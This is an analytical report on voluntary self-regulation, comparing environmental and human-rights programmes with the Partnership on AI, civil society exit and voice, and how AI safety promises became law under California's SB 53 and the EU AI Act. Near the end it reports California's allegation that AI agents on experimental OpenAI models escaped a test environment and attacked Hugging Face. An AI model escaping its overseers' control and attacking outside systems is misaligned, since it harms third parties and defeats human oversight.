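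A companion study, Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), reported that in a sample of over 3,000 plants, certified plants reduced their pollution emissions more than uncertified ones.

Potoski and Prakash conjectured that outside audits discouraged deliberate cheating and that the management system helped plants find violations they did not know about, but they did not test this. The certificate's commercial value could also explain the result. Ford required its suppliers to obtain one, so a supplier that lost its certificate might also lose Ford's business, a serious penalty even though ISO does not impose it.

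The law may have mattered even more. The plants in the study already faced government inspectors and fines, so the standard gave them an organised way to do what the law required. Potoski and Prakash did not claim that it would work as well under weaker laws. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), their later study of many countries, found that the standard's effect depended on how strict each country's regulations were.

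In *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy*, the law professor Coglianese reviewed ISO 14001 and certificates for sustainable forestry and energy-efficient buildings. Few eligible businesses took part in any of the three, and the environmental benefits seemed rather small. Coglianese did not reject voluntary standards, which may be better than nothing when legislators cannot agree on a law. But anyone who expects them to solve a large problem will probably be disappointed.

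### Does it help to have critics in the room?

Chemical companies ran Responsible Care themselves, whereas the Partnership includes civil society groups on its board and in its projects. These groups might notice broken promises that a trade association would rather ignore. If so, multistakeholder bodies should do better than industry programmes.

*Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is a broad assessment of whether voluntary programmes work in other industries. It was published by MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. MSI Integrity had spent a decade studying what it called multi-stakeholder initiatives, interviewing hundreds of people and analysing more than 1,500 pages of rules and procedures. The report covers forty international initiatives, including Fairtrade International, the Forest Stewardship Council and the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm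 Oil. Most deal with farming, forestry, mining, energy or consumer goods. The only one classed under technology is the Global Network Initiative.

The Partnership was not among the forty initiatives MSI Integrity examined. Those initiatives set international standards affecting human rights and had some way of assuring the public that members complied, such as monitoring, reporting or a complaints procedure. The Partnership describes no general mechanism of this kind, so most of the forty had stricter formal requirements than it did.

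MSI Integrity nevertheless concluded that "this grand experiment has failed" as a way to protect human rights and hold companies to account. Much of its evidence concerned how the initiatives checked on their members. Most required no unannounced audits. Auditors had approved factories that later caught fire or collapsed. Of the eighteen initiatives that could discipline members, only eleven published a list of those they had suspended or expelled. Almost a third gave victims no way to complain to the initiative itself.

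Including civil society groups did not solve these problems. They sat on nearly all the governing bodies that disclosed their composition, but they usually had less money than the companies and needed corporate support for any major reform. Slow procedures also wore them down, and some eventually left. The people the standards were meant to protect, such as farm workers, had seats on only 13% of the governing bodies. A company that did not want to correct an abuse could withdraw, much as a company can leave the Partnership.

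The report is more convincing about weak procedures than about weak results. In the previous five years, only five of the twenty oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on the people they were supposed to protect. Most of the twenty either claimed broad benefits without sharing evidence or published nothing about their effects. That is a fair criticism, but missing evidence cannot show that the initiatives failed, and MSI Integrity had no comparison group like the one King and Lenox used. It found that outside research, most of it on farming and forestry, had mixed and inconclusive results, which makes "failed" a strong word.

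MSI Integrity and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published responses in a joint blog series, *Rethinking MSIs*, which Evans and Ostrow (2020) reviewed that December. One contributor answered "not so fast" to the question of whether it was time to bury multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs). The contributor began with the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement, saying they had exposed fatal weaknesses in national and global governance. Given those weaknesses, it would be unfair to measure a voluntary initiative against a perfect law if the real alternative is a law that nobody enforces, or no law at all.

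In its report, MSI Integrity also accepted that the initiatives were useful for learning, experiments and building trust, and that they could achieve good results when companies were truly committed to change. It wanted governments to add binding rules, not to abolish the initiatives. The Partnership could accept nearly all of this, because its four goals are mostly about discussion and best practice. It would find it harder to defend the further claim that discussion changes what reluctant companies do.

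### How much depends on audits and penalties?

An audit can show that a company has broken its commitments, but the company may not care unless the breach has consequences. The evidence fits this fairly well. Responsible Care added auditors and showed no measurable gain. ISO 14001 also had auditors, but its members had customers who wanted the certificate and inspectors who could fine them. This doesn't prove that the customers and inspectors made the difference, since the two programmes differed in other ways and researchers studied them with different methods.

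King and Lenox cited nuclear power as an industry whose own checks were backed by enforcement. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear companies, assesses its members' plants. It twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the association in detail, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But it had an easier task than most industry bodies, because it had few members and regulation limited the competition between them. King later wrote for the Tuck School of Business that effective programmes rely on impartial checks on compliance and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

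Audits could still help the Partnership, even if they changed nothing by themselves. Suppose an auditor reported that a member had released a model without the outside testing the Partnership recommends. The ACLU could publicise the finding, a business customer could ask about it before signing a contract, and a legislator could cite it in a hearing. At present, they would have to discover the lapse themselves.

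### From pollution to AI

Some of these results should apply to AI better than others. AI companies have similar reasons for joining a voluntary programme. One company's scandal can damage trust in all of them, as the Bhopal disaster hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it, and a company with a poor record may want the respectability of membership.

Harm from AI is much harder to measure than pollution. A pound of arsenic is the same substance at every plant, and companies must report it by law. Unfair decisions and misleading answers have no comparable unit, and a developer may change its model several times a year. An auditor can more easily check whether a company took specific steps, such as letting outsiders test a model before release. But a company can take every such step and still release a harmful model, just as a plant can have an excellent management system and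 still pollute.

King and Lenox could compare about 1,500 companies, but only a few build the most capable AI models, so researchers will probably never have an equally good statistical test of a voluntary programme for those developers. A small group is easier to watch, however. Journalists and campaigners can follow every major model release, which nobody could do for thousands of chemical plants.

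Voluntary programmes may also work less well in AI than the pollution studies suggest. ISO 14001 helped American plants obey existing clean-air rules. Much of the Partnership's advice concerns conduct on which the law is unsettled, so a company that ignores it may face no action from regulators.

The early results on chemical accidents suggest that voluntary advice has the best chance when ignoring it would hurt the company itself. If a company's AI system makes mistakes that cost its customers money, they will complain or leave, so the company has good reason to accept advice on reliability. That reason is weaker when the system helps the police to follow people who were never customers, because most of the harm falls on others. Access Now cared most about harms of this kind.

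## Does a civil society group achieve more by leaving or by staying?

A civil society group that leaves the Partnership loses its access to company staff and its chance to influence drafts, but it saves time and stops lending its reputation to the companies. One departure puts little pressure on the companies, because the Partnership has dozens of other nonprofit members. A joint walkout should be harder to ignore, though the best-known one, from American talks on facial recognition in 2015, did not change the result.

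### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A shopper who switches coffee brands uses exit, while a parent who keeps a child at a bad school and argues with the head teacher uses voice.

Complaints often work better when the person complaining could leave. But departures can also weaken the pressure to improve, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. If the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the head teacher hears fewer complaints and the school may get worse. Similarly, if groups like Access Now leave the Partnership, companies may find the remaining nonprofits easier to satisfy.

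Hirschman also saw that some people can't fully escape an organisation by leaving it. Access Now could resign from the Partnership, but the people it defends would still live with the member companies' products. It was therefore choosing whether to complain from inside the Partnership or from outside.

### The advice to quit

In December 2018, during the dispute over California's Senate Bill 10, Rodrigo Ochigame argued that the only viable strategy for academic and nonprofit members was to "quit PAI, make a public statement, and form a counter alliance", according to The Intercept. A colleague at the MIT Media Lab suggested redirecting the money the lab spent on supporting the Partnership to organisations doing more substantial work on criminal justice.

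Their main argument was that civil society members lend the companies legitimacy. A newspaper reader who sees the ACLU and MIT on a list of members may assume that they approve of what the companies are doing, or at least monitor it. The Partnership can also present itself as a voice for groups that have little control over it. According to the Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, attended the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 "to represent civil society". The report listed 74 of the Partnership's 119 partners, including OpenAI, as civil society.

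Campaigners have made the same argument about Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about which posts to remove. A coalition wrote in Accountable Tech's *Advocacy groups release open letter urging Facebook Oversight Board members* that the "toothless" board gave Facebook "a false air of legitimacy". It asked the board's members to demand immediate changes "or walk away".

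Hirschman described a related danger in President Johnson's administration, where officials who doubted the Vietnam War became accepted as house dissenters. Their colleagues could feel they had heard the other side, and discounted the objections because they knew who would make them. A rights group that objects to facial recognition at every meeting could end up in the same position.

It is unclear how much legitimacy the companies gain. Researchers could test this by showing people a company's promises about AI, mentioning the ACLU's participation to only half of them, and asking everyone whether the government should regulate the company. If both groups gave the same answers, the argument for quitting would be much weaker.

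One of Ochigame's colleagues went too far, if taken literally, in claiming that no nonprofit "has any power in PAI." The bylaws give nonprofits half the board seats, and criticism from members had persuaded the staff to add a sentence to the statement on Senate Bill 10. But the claim is much harder to refute if power means getting a company to change a product.

The Media Lab stayed and is still on the Partnership's 2025 list. Ochigame thought such alliances were too convenient to break. The lab's director, Joichi Ito, would raise moral concerns with executives and investors while also asking them for money, and an organisation can't easily threaten to leave when it hopes for a donation.

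### The case for staying

Besides commenting on drafts, partners can suggest topics for the Partnership to work on, according to its *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021). WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video to document abuses, made good use of its membership. When it joined, it announced that it would co-chair a new working group on AI's influence on society, starting with the media. In 2021 WITNESS and the Partnership held two meetings with journalists, activists and researchers in Africa and South America about software that detects faked video.

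They discussed who should have access to these detectors. If anyone can use one, forgers can test their fakes against it until they find a version that passes. If only a few large companies have it, an activist in Nairobi may be unable to prove that a video is fake. A discussion among American companies could easily have overlooked the activist's problem. Sam Gregory of WITNESS said in the Partnership on AI's report for 2019 that its work had helped produce a response "not just centered on the Global North".

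WITNESS therefore seems to have influenced what the Partnership discussed. That is easier than influencing what companies sell, especially when the companies had their own reasons to want progress on the subject.

The ACLU has also become more involved. Esha Bhandari, one of its lawyers, sat on the steering committee for AI safety and joined the board in 2024. In the Partnership on AI's 2023 report, she called the Partnership's guidance on large general-purpose models "a critical contribution to public discussion". Her praise is evidence that a well-informed critic found the work useful. But it appeared beside praise from a Meta vice-president, so it also gave the companies some of the credibility that Ochigame's colleagues had warned about.

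The same report gives one of the better examples of possible influence on a company. It says that OpenAI committed to following the Partnership's guidelines on the treatment of data workers, who label and check the material used to train AI, when developing GPT-4 and later versions. The Partnership named both the company and the practice, but did not describe how OpenAI had treated these workers before or whether their pay or conditions improved.

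Membership can help a nonprofit even if no company changes its behavior. In 2024 the Partnership on AI set up a committee on AI and philanthropy. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Janet Haven of Data & Society sat on it with people from the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Google.org. Nonprofits depend largely on grants, so meeting funders is valuable to them and may make them more reluctant to leave.

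Partners can still criticize companies publicly. The ACLU, Amnesty and EFF backed bans on facial recognition while they were members. The ACLU also sued Clearview AI under an Illinois privacy law without leaving the Partnership. Clearview had built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, and in a 2022 settlement it agreed to stop offering the database to most private companies in the United States.

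A small group has more reason to stay than a famous one. Amnesty has a fair chance of getting an answer if it writes to a large technology company, but a local group of warehouse workers may not know whom to write to. Few organisations besides the Partnership would arrange for that group to meet the company's engineers. Access Now already had contacts in Brussels and at the United Nations, so it could replace the Partnership more easily.

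### When would a threat to leave work?

No study has examined threats to leave the Partnership, but the members' incentives suggest when such a threat might succeed. Companies will make a concession to keep a member only if they believe that the member will otherwise leave and that its departure would harm them more than the concession would.

Suppose the companies together value the credibility they get from fifty nonprofits at $5 million a year, and each nonprofit contributes an equal share. Losing one would cost them $100,000 a year. They would not spend $1 million a year on a consultation procedure to keep one group, but they would to keep eleven.

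In reality the shares are unequal. Companies probably gain more from the ACLU's presence than from a product-testing laboratory's. Each group's value also depends on who else is there. The first well-known rights group to leave may do little damage, because the companies can point to the others, but the last one could do a lot.

The Partnership on AI can replace departing members fairly quickly, at least in number. After Access Now left, it still listed slightly more nonprofits than the year before. It did not seem short of applicants, since it wrote in January 2020 that it was considering new partners only "on a limited basis". It had 95 partners in 2021 and 142 by June 2026. But a new member does not necessarily bring the same expertise or reputation. For example, the Open Library Foundation, which joined in 2026, would be a poor substitute for Amnesty in a discussion of policing.

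A joint threat to leave would be stronger but harder to organise. Each group might prefer to stay while the others left, keeping its access and gaining influence over drafts. It might also worry that the others would back down. Signing a public letter with a deadline would help, because a group that broke its promise would embarrass itself.

Whether a threat to leave works also depends on the demand. Ten groups could threaten to leave unless companies agreed to answer their written objections before launching certain products. Agreeing would take the companies some staff time. Companies that sell facial recognition would lose much more if they agreed to stop selling it, and they could leave the Partnership themselves, as Baidu did.

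The threat to leave also has to come while there is still time to bargain. Access Now published its complaints when it resigned, so a company that first learned of them then could no longer keep it as a member by making a concession. Access Now may have warned the Partnership privately, but its letter does not mention a warning. EFF was also too late to bargain when it left the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. According to CircleID's *EFF Resigns from World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) over EME Decision* (2017), EFF resigned because the W3C had published a standard for copy protection in web browsers.

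### Which groups left?

Several other prominent groups have disappeared from the Partnership's lists, but Access Now is the only civil society group known so far to have resigned publicly. The table shows which groups appeared in four of the Partnership's annual reports. The first two came out in January 2020 and February 2021.

| Group | 2019 report | 2020 report | 2023 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
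| Access Now | Yes | No | No | No |
| Amnesty International | Yes | No | No | No |
| UNI Global Union | Yes | No | No | No |
| EFF | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human Rights Watch | No | No | No | No |
| ACLU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Now Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARTICLE 19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MIT Media Lab | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

VentureBeat still called Human Rights Watch a member in October 2020, but the Partnership's own list is probably the better evidence.

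Like Access Now, Amnesty and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, are listed as members in the first report but not in the second. Neither group is known to have given a reason, so their departures can't be assumed to be part of a coordinated protest. In the report for 2019, Christina Colclough, who then worked at UNI Global Union, praised the Partnership's "invaluable spaces" for discussion. She joined its board in 2025.

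EFF left the list of partners between the 2020 and 2023 reports. It had published its reasons when it left other bodies, so its silence about the Partnership is slightly surprising. But a staff member who attended the meetings may have changed jobs, or EFF may have decided that the work took too much time. The Partnership also revised its process for working with partners in 2021, which could have led inactive members to drop out.

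The groups that stayed include some of the companies' most persistent critics. ARTICLE 19 remained a member although it judged Facebook harshly in 2019. It may value the information it gets, or hope for more influence later. Its continued membership does not show that it has changed its view of Facebook.

### Access Now after the Partnership

After resigning, Access Now continued to campaign for bans on biometric surveillance, which uses systems that identify or classify people by physical features such as their faces. The joint call of June 2021 was part of that campaign.

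The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gave these campaigners part of what they wanted. Its bans have applied since February 2025. They can be compared with four of the red lines that Access Now had proposed in June 2020:

- Indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public places: the Act generally bans the police from using live facial recognition there, but allows it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious cases. The police may also search recorded footage under certain conditions.
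- Predictive policing: the Act bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime only if it relies solely on profiling or personality traits.
- General-purpose scoring of citizens: the Act bans scoring people on their behaviour or character if it leads to treatment that is unjustified or unrelated to the original information.
- Autonomous weapons: the Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

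The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. It forbids software that uses people's biometric data to guess their race, religion or sexual orientation. Gender is not on that list, so the Act does not ban outright a shop screen that guesses a customer's gender, one of the uses Access Now had objected to.

Access Now was unhappy with the exceptions in the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament had voted in 2023 to ban live facial recognition in public places completely, but national governments insisted on exceptions for the police. So campaigning for a law also ended in a compromise, but a company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

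It is hard to say how much Access Now's departure contributed to this result. Many other groups worked on the law, and Access Now had published its list of red lines while it was still in the Partnership. Leaving may have freed some staff time for the campaign, but Access Now could have campaigned without leaving.

In 2026 Access Now went further than the Partnership's members would probably have agreed to go. Its *Joint statement on AI in warfare* called on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for choosing and attacking military targets. It covered large language models as well as remote biometric surveillance. The 137 organisations that signed it included Amnesty and Meedan, a technology nonprofit on the Partnership's 2025 list, so a partner could support the campaign without leaving.

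Amnesty had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about their policies on military uses of generative AI, but only OpenAI had replied by the time the statement came out. A reply is less than the regular consultation Access Now had wanted from companies in the Partnership, but OpenAI did answer Amnesty when it was no longer on the Partnership's list.

Dozens of Google and Google DeepMind employees and seven OpenAI employees also signed the statement as individuals. More than 560 Google employees had signed a separate letter in April 2026 asking the company not to let the US government use its AI in classified military operations. Employees may have more leverage than nonprofits, because a company can find another nonprofit for a workshop more easily than it can replace hundreds of skilled engineers. The statement does not report that any company cancelled a contract as a result.

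### Walkouts from other bodies

EFF's departure from the Global Network Initiative (GNI) is a close comparison. GNI brings together technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics to agree how companies should respond when governments demand censorship or users' data. Unlike the Partnership, it has outside assessors examine its member companies. EFF resigned on 10 October 2013, after five years as a member (EFF, 2013). Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency had shown that companies could not discuss some of the secret orders they received.

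GNI expected members to stand by joint statements and assessments, but EFF could no longer trust the information behind them. EFF did not accuse the companies of acting in bad faith. It credited GNI with helping to make companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and noted that many now published reports on government demands. In its press release, EFF said it would keep advising GNI and the companies from outside.

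After EFF resigned, GNI continued its assessments. It published those of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in January 2014 and appointed a new board in March, according to its *GNI Presents 2013 Annual Report* (2014). That January, the US government agreed to let companies publish approximate numbers of secret orders. Several companies had gone to court for that permission, and their lawsuits explain the change better than EFF's resignation does.

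Two more members left GNI in 2016. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complained in *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) that the board had retreated from checking whether companies met GNI's standards. The centre had spent a year pressing for reforms, and it objected to terms for admitting seven telecommunications companies before GNI had settled these questions. The companies became full members the following year. Human Rights in China, a founding member, praised GNI's work in *HRIC Resigns Global Network Initiative Membership* (2016) but wanted to put its resources elsewhere.

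GNI therefore lost three non-company members in under three years, but they left at different times and for different reasons, so the companies never had to choose between making a single reform and losing all three.

In June 2015, nine privacy groups, including the ACLU and EFF, together walked out of US Commerce Department talks on a voluntary code for companies that use facial recognition. The talks had lasted sixteen months. The groups said in a joint statement that companies would not accept even a basic rule that people should be able to walk down a street without unknown companies identifying them by name.

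The talks continued without them. In 2016 the remaining participants, mostly from industry, finished recommendations that did not generally require a person's consent. The walkout made it harder to present the recommendations as a consensus, but the companies could accept that because the alternative was usually no federal rule. Illinois law already required companies to get consent before collecting face data and allowed people to sue. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case under that law.

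The ACLU and EFF remained willing to talk to companies after the walkout, and both had joined the Partnership by the end of May 2017, less than two years later.

Global Witness, which investigates corruption and abuse in the natural resource trade, had even more standing in the organisation it left. Its research in the 1990s helped create the Kimberley Process, in which governments certify that rough diamonds have not funded rebel wars. Diamond companies and civil society groups take part as observers. Global Witness left in December 2011, after the scheme had allowed exports from Zimbabwe's Marange fields, where soldiers had killed miners and other people had been beaten and forced to work.

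Its departure attracted wide publicity but did not fix the scheme's main weakness. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels, which leaves out abuses by a government's own forces. Attempts to broaden the definition failed in 2012 and 2019. Changes need consensus among the governments, some of which profit from the diamonds in question. Another founding civil society group, IMPACT, left in 2017.

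Threats to leave may be more effective than these cases suggest. A group that wins a concession by threatening to leave will usually stay, so it won't appear in a list of resignations, and outsiders may never hear about the threat. Minutes of private meetings at GNI or the Partnership might record some of these successes.

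## How have voluntary AI safety promises become law?

Legislators have begun to turn some of the AI industry's voluntary safety practices into legal duties, which a company cannot escape by resigning from the Partnership. California now requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety policies, and the European Union accepts a code of practice as a way to show compliance with its AI Act. The Partnership took part in some of the related discussions, but there is little evidence that it changed either law's requirements.

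### Five ways a promise can become binding

Suppose several AI companies promise to let outside researchers test their models before release. That promise could become binding in at least five ways:

1. Legislators copy the practice into a statute that covers every company of a certain kind. They also decide who may enforce it, usually a regulator or public prosecutor and sometimes the people harmed.
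2. Legislators order each company to publish a safety policy and obey it. The company writes much of the content, but a public official can punish it for breaking its own rules.
3. A regulator accepts a code of practice as one way to show compliance with a broader law. The regulator can punish a company for breaking that law, whether or not the company signed the code.
4. A consumer protection agency treats a broken public promise as deception. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can bring such cases.
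5. A customer, such as a hospital buying a chatbot, writes the practice into a contract. The customer can then cancel or sue, but outsiders usually cannot.

An agency that relies on deception law does not need a new AI statute. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then making it public. Facebook accepted an order to stop, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order. But a promise must be specific to be shown false, and most of the Partnership's tenets are too vague for that.

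### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation* named them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test major new models before release, to publish what the models could and could not do, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

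The companies intended these commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Until then, nobody could fine them for breaking the commitments, except perhaps under laws against deception.

In a joint proposal, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that technology companies had made ethical promises while they "slashed AI ethics teams" and ignored internal warnings. The groups wanted companies to prove that their products were not harmful before release, as drug makers must.

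In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that made part of that year's package of voluntary commitments compulsory. It required developers to give the government their safety test results if they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. An executive order can make a promise binding quickly, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly, as President Trump did in January 2025.

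Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would recognise and manage severe risks, and setting thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

### How California wrote SB 53

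California first tried to go further than the companies had. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have needed outside auditors and a way to shut a dangerous model down, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

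Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report to write a narrower bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Most of its requirements apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

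The table compares the main promises with what SB 53 requires of these large developers.

| Practice | Voluntary promise | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Have outsiders test major models before release (2023) | Explain the company's approach to outside testing, and disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Public reports | Publish models' abilities and limits (2023) | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model |
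| Protecting model weights | Invest in security (2023) | Describe security practices and follow them |
| Danger thresholds | Define intolerable risks (2024) | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Holding back a model | Do not develop or deploy it if its risks stay above the thresholds (2024) | None, unless the company's own framework says so |
| Marking AI-generated content | Develop labels or watermarks (2023) | None |

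The law also imposes duties that the companies had not accepted in 2023 or 2024. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

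SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A facial recognition system that led the police to arrest innocent people one at a time would not qualify, so SB 53 does little about the harms that most worried Access Now.

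### What happens if a company breaks its own rules?

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" the safety framework it publishes. If a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model for help with making weapons, and the company skips the test to release a model sooner, the state's attorney general can now sue. Before SB 53, critics could complain that the company had broken its word.

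The company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. It also has a reason to write a vague framework, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise of a specific test. The assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for the disclosures.

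The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That would be 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue if it were $500 million, and less for a bigger developer. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so a group like the ACLU could report a breach but not sue over it under these provisions.

The first big test came in July 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI reportedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

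Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm. Wiener called choosing the narrower law a mistake.

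California sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of misleading and endangering the public. The complaint's title page cites older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state, which still has to prove its case, alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing.

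If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which might matter more than a $1 million fine. The case also makes public safety promises more useful to outsiders, since the state can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. But other companies may respond by promising less.

California Attorney General Bonta's office had already served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law.

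### Could a federal law override California's?

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding these state rules, though several members wanted one. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

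In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set national standards for transparency, incident reports and risk assessments so that developers would not face differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also require independent audits, which SB 53 does not. A federal law could therefore be stricter than California's in some respects, even if it stopped states from adding their own rules.

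SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress passed a weaker standard and barred stronger state laws, companies could lose some of their current duties in California. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thought their victory could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

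### The European code of practice

In the European Union, the law came before the code. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, among other duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Under the Act, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

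These duties are broad, so the Act called for a code of practice explaining how companies could fulfil them. The European Commission's AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society groups and elsewhere could comment through working groups and written consultations. The experts published three drafts before the final code appeared in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

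Civil society groups took part in this process, but some were dissatisfied with it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which investigate lobbying, complained that companies developing models had attended special workshops with the drafters. Other participants were mostly limited to large online meetings, where they could do little more than submit questions and vote for other people's. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the talks because it thought the draft did too little to protect access to reliable information.

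Companies will have to follow the code, so it made practical sense to ask them what was feasible. But a company's view of what is feasible depends partly on what it wants to pay for, and civil society groups needed the same chance to question its answers.

Rights groups also objected when a later draft made it optional for companies to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination. The final code lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over those.

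Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Membership of the Partnership did not reliably predict who would sign, since Meta refused despite having helped found it and Anthropic signed although it is not on the Partnership's list of members.

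By refusing, Meta gave up a convenient way to show compliance, but it still has to obey the AI Act. It must persuade the Commission by other means and may face more questions.

The Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while California can seek up to $1 million for one violation. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the provider to withdraw it. It has had these powers for only four months, so it has had little time to show how strictly it will use them.

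### What did the Partnership contribute?

The Partnership on AI lists "Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice" among its policy work for 2025, and notes that the Commission and the member states' AI Board approved the code. The Partnership contributed to the process, as did hundreds of others. The code shares a good deal with the Partnership's 2023 guidance on large models, including outside testing and documentation. But it overlaps as much with the Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks, so the resemblance does not show where the drafters got their ideas.

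The Partnership could reasonably claim some influence if it had proposed a specific duty and the drafters had then added it in similar words, though another participant might have proposed the same duty.

In its report for 2024, the Partnership on AI also listed citations of its work in three documents from NIST, the US standards institute, and in others from the Departments of Labor and State, the telecommunications agency NTIA and the aid agency USAID. Rebecca Finlay, its chief executive, wrote that government bodies had noted its guidance "as inputs to public policies", which is a modest and fair description. The report went further and said the citations showed its work had inspired "innovations in public policy".

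Two of the three NIST documents it linked to were drafts for public comment, one on AI-generated content and the other on the misuse of powerful models. The third, NIST's profile of generative AI risks, cites the Partnership's glossary of methods for making synthetic media easier to identify. An agency can cite a glossary for its definitions without adopting any recommendation from the organisation that wrote it.

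Adoption would mean that NIST told companies to follow a practice because the Partnership had recommended it. The practice still would not be binding, because companies may ignore NIST's guidance too. A legislator, a government buyer or someone else with legal authority would have to require it.

The Partnership's influence is less evident in SB 53. The assembly committee named SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the expert group's report as inspirations for the bill. The bill's three sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, none of which is on the Partnership's 2025 list of partners.

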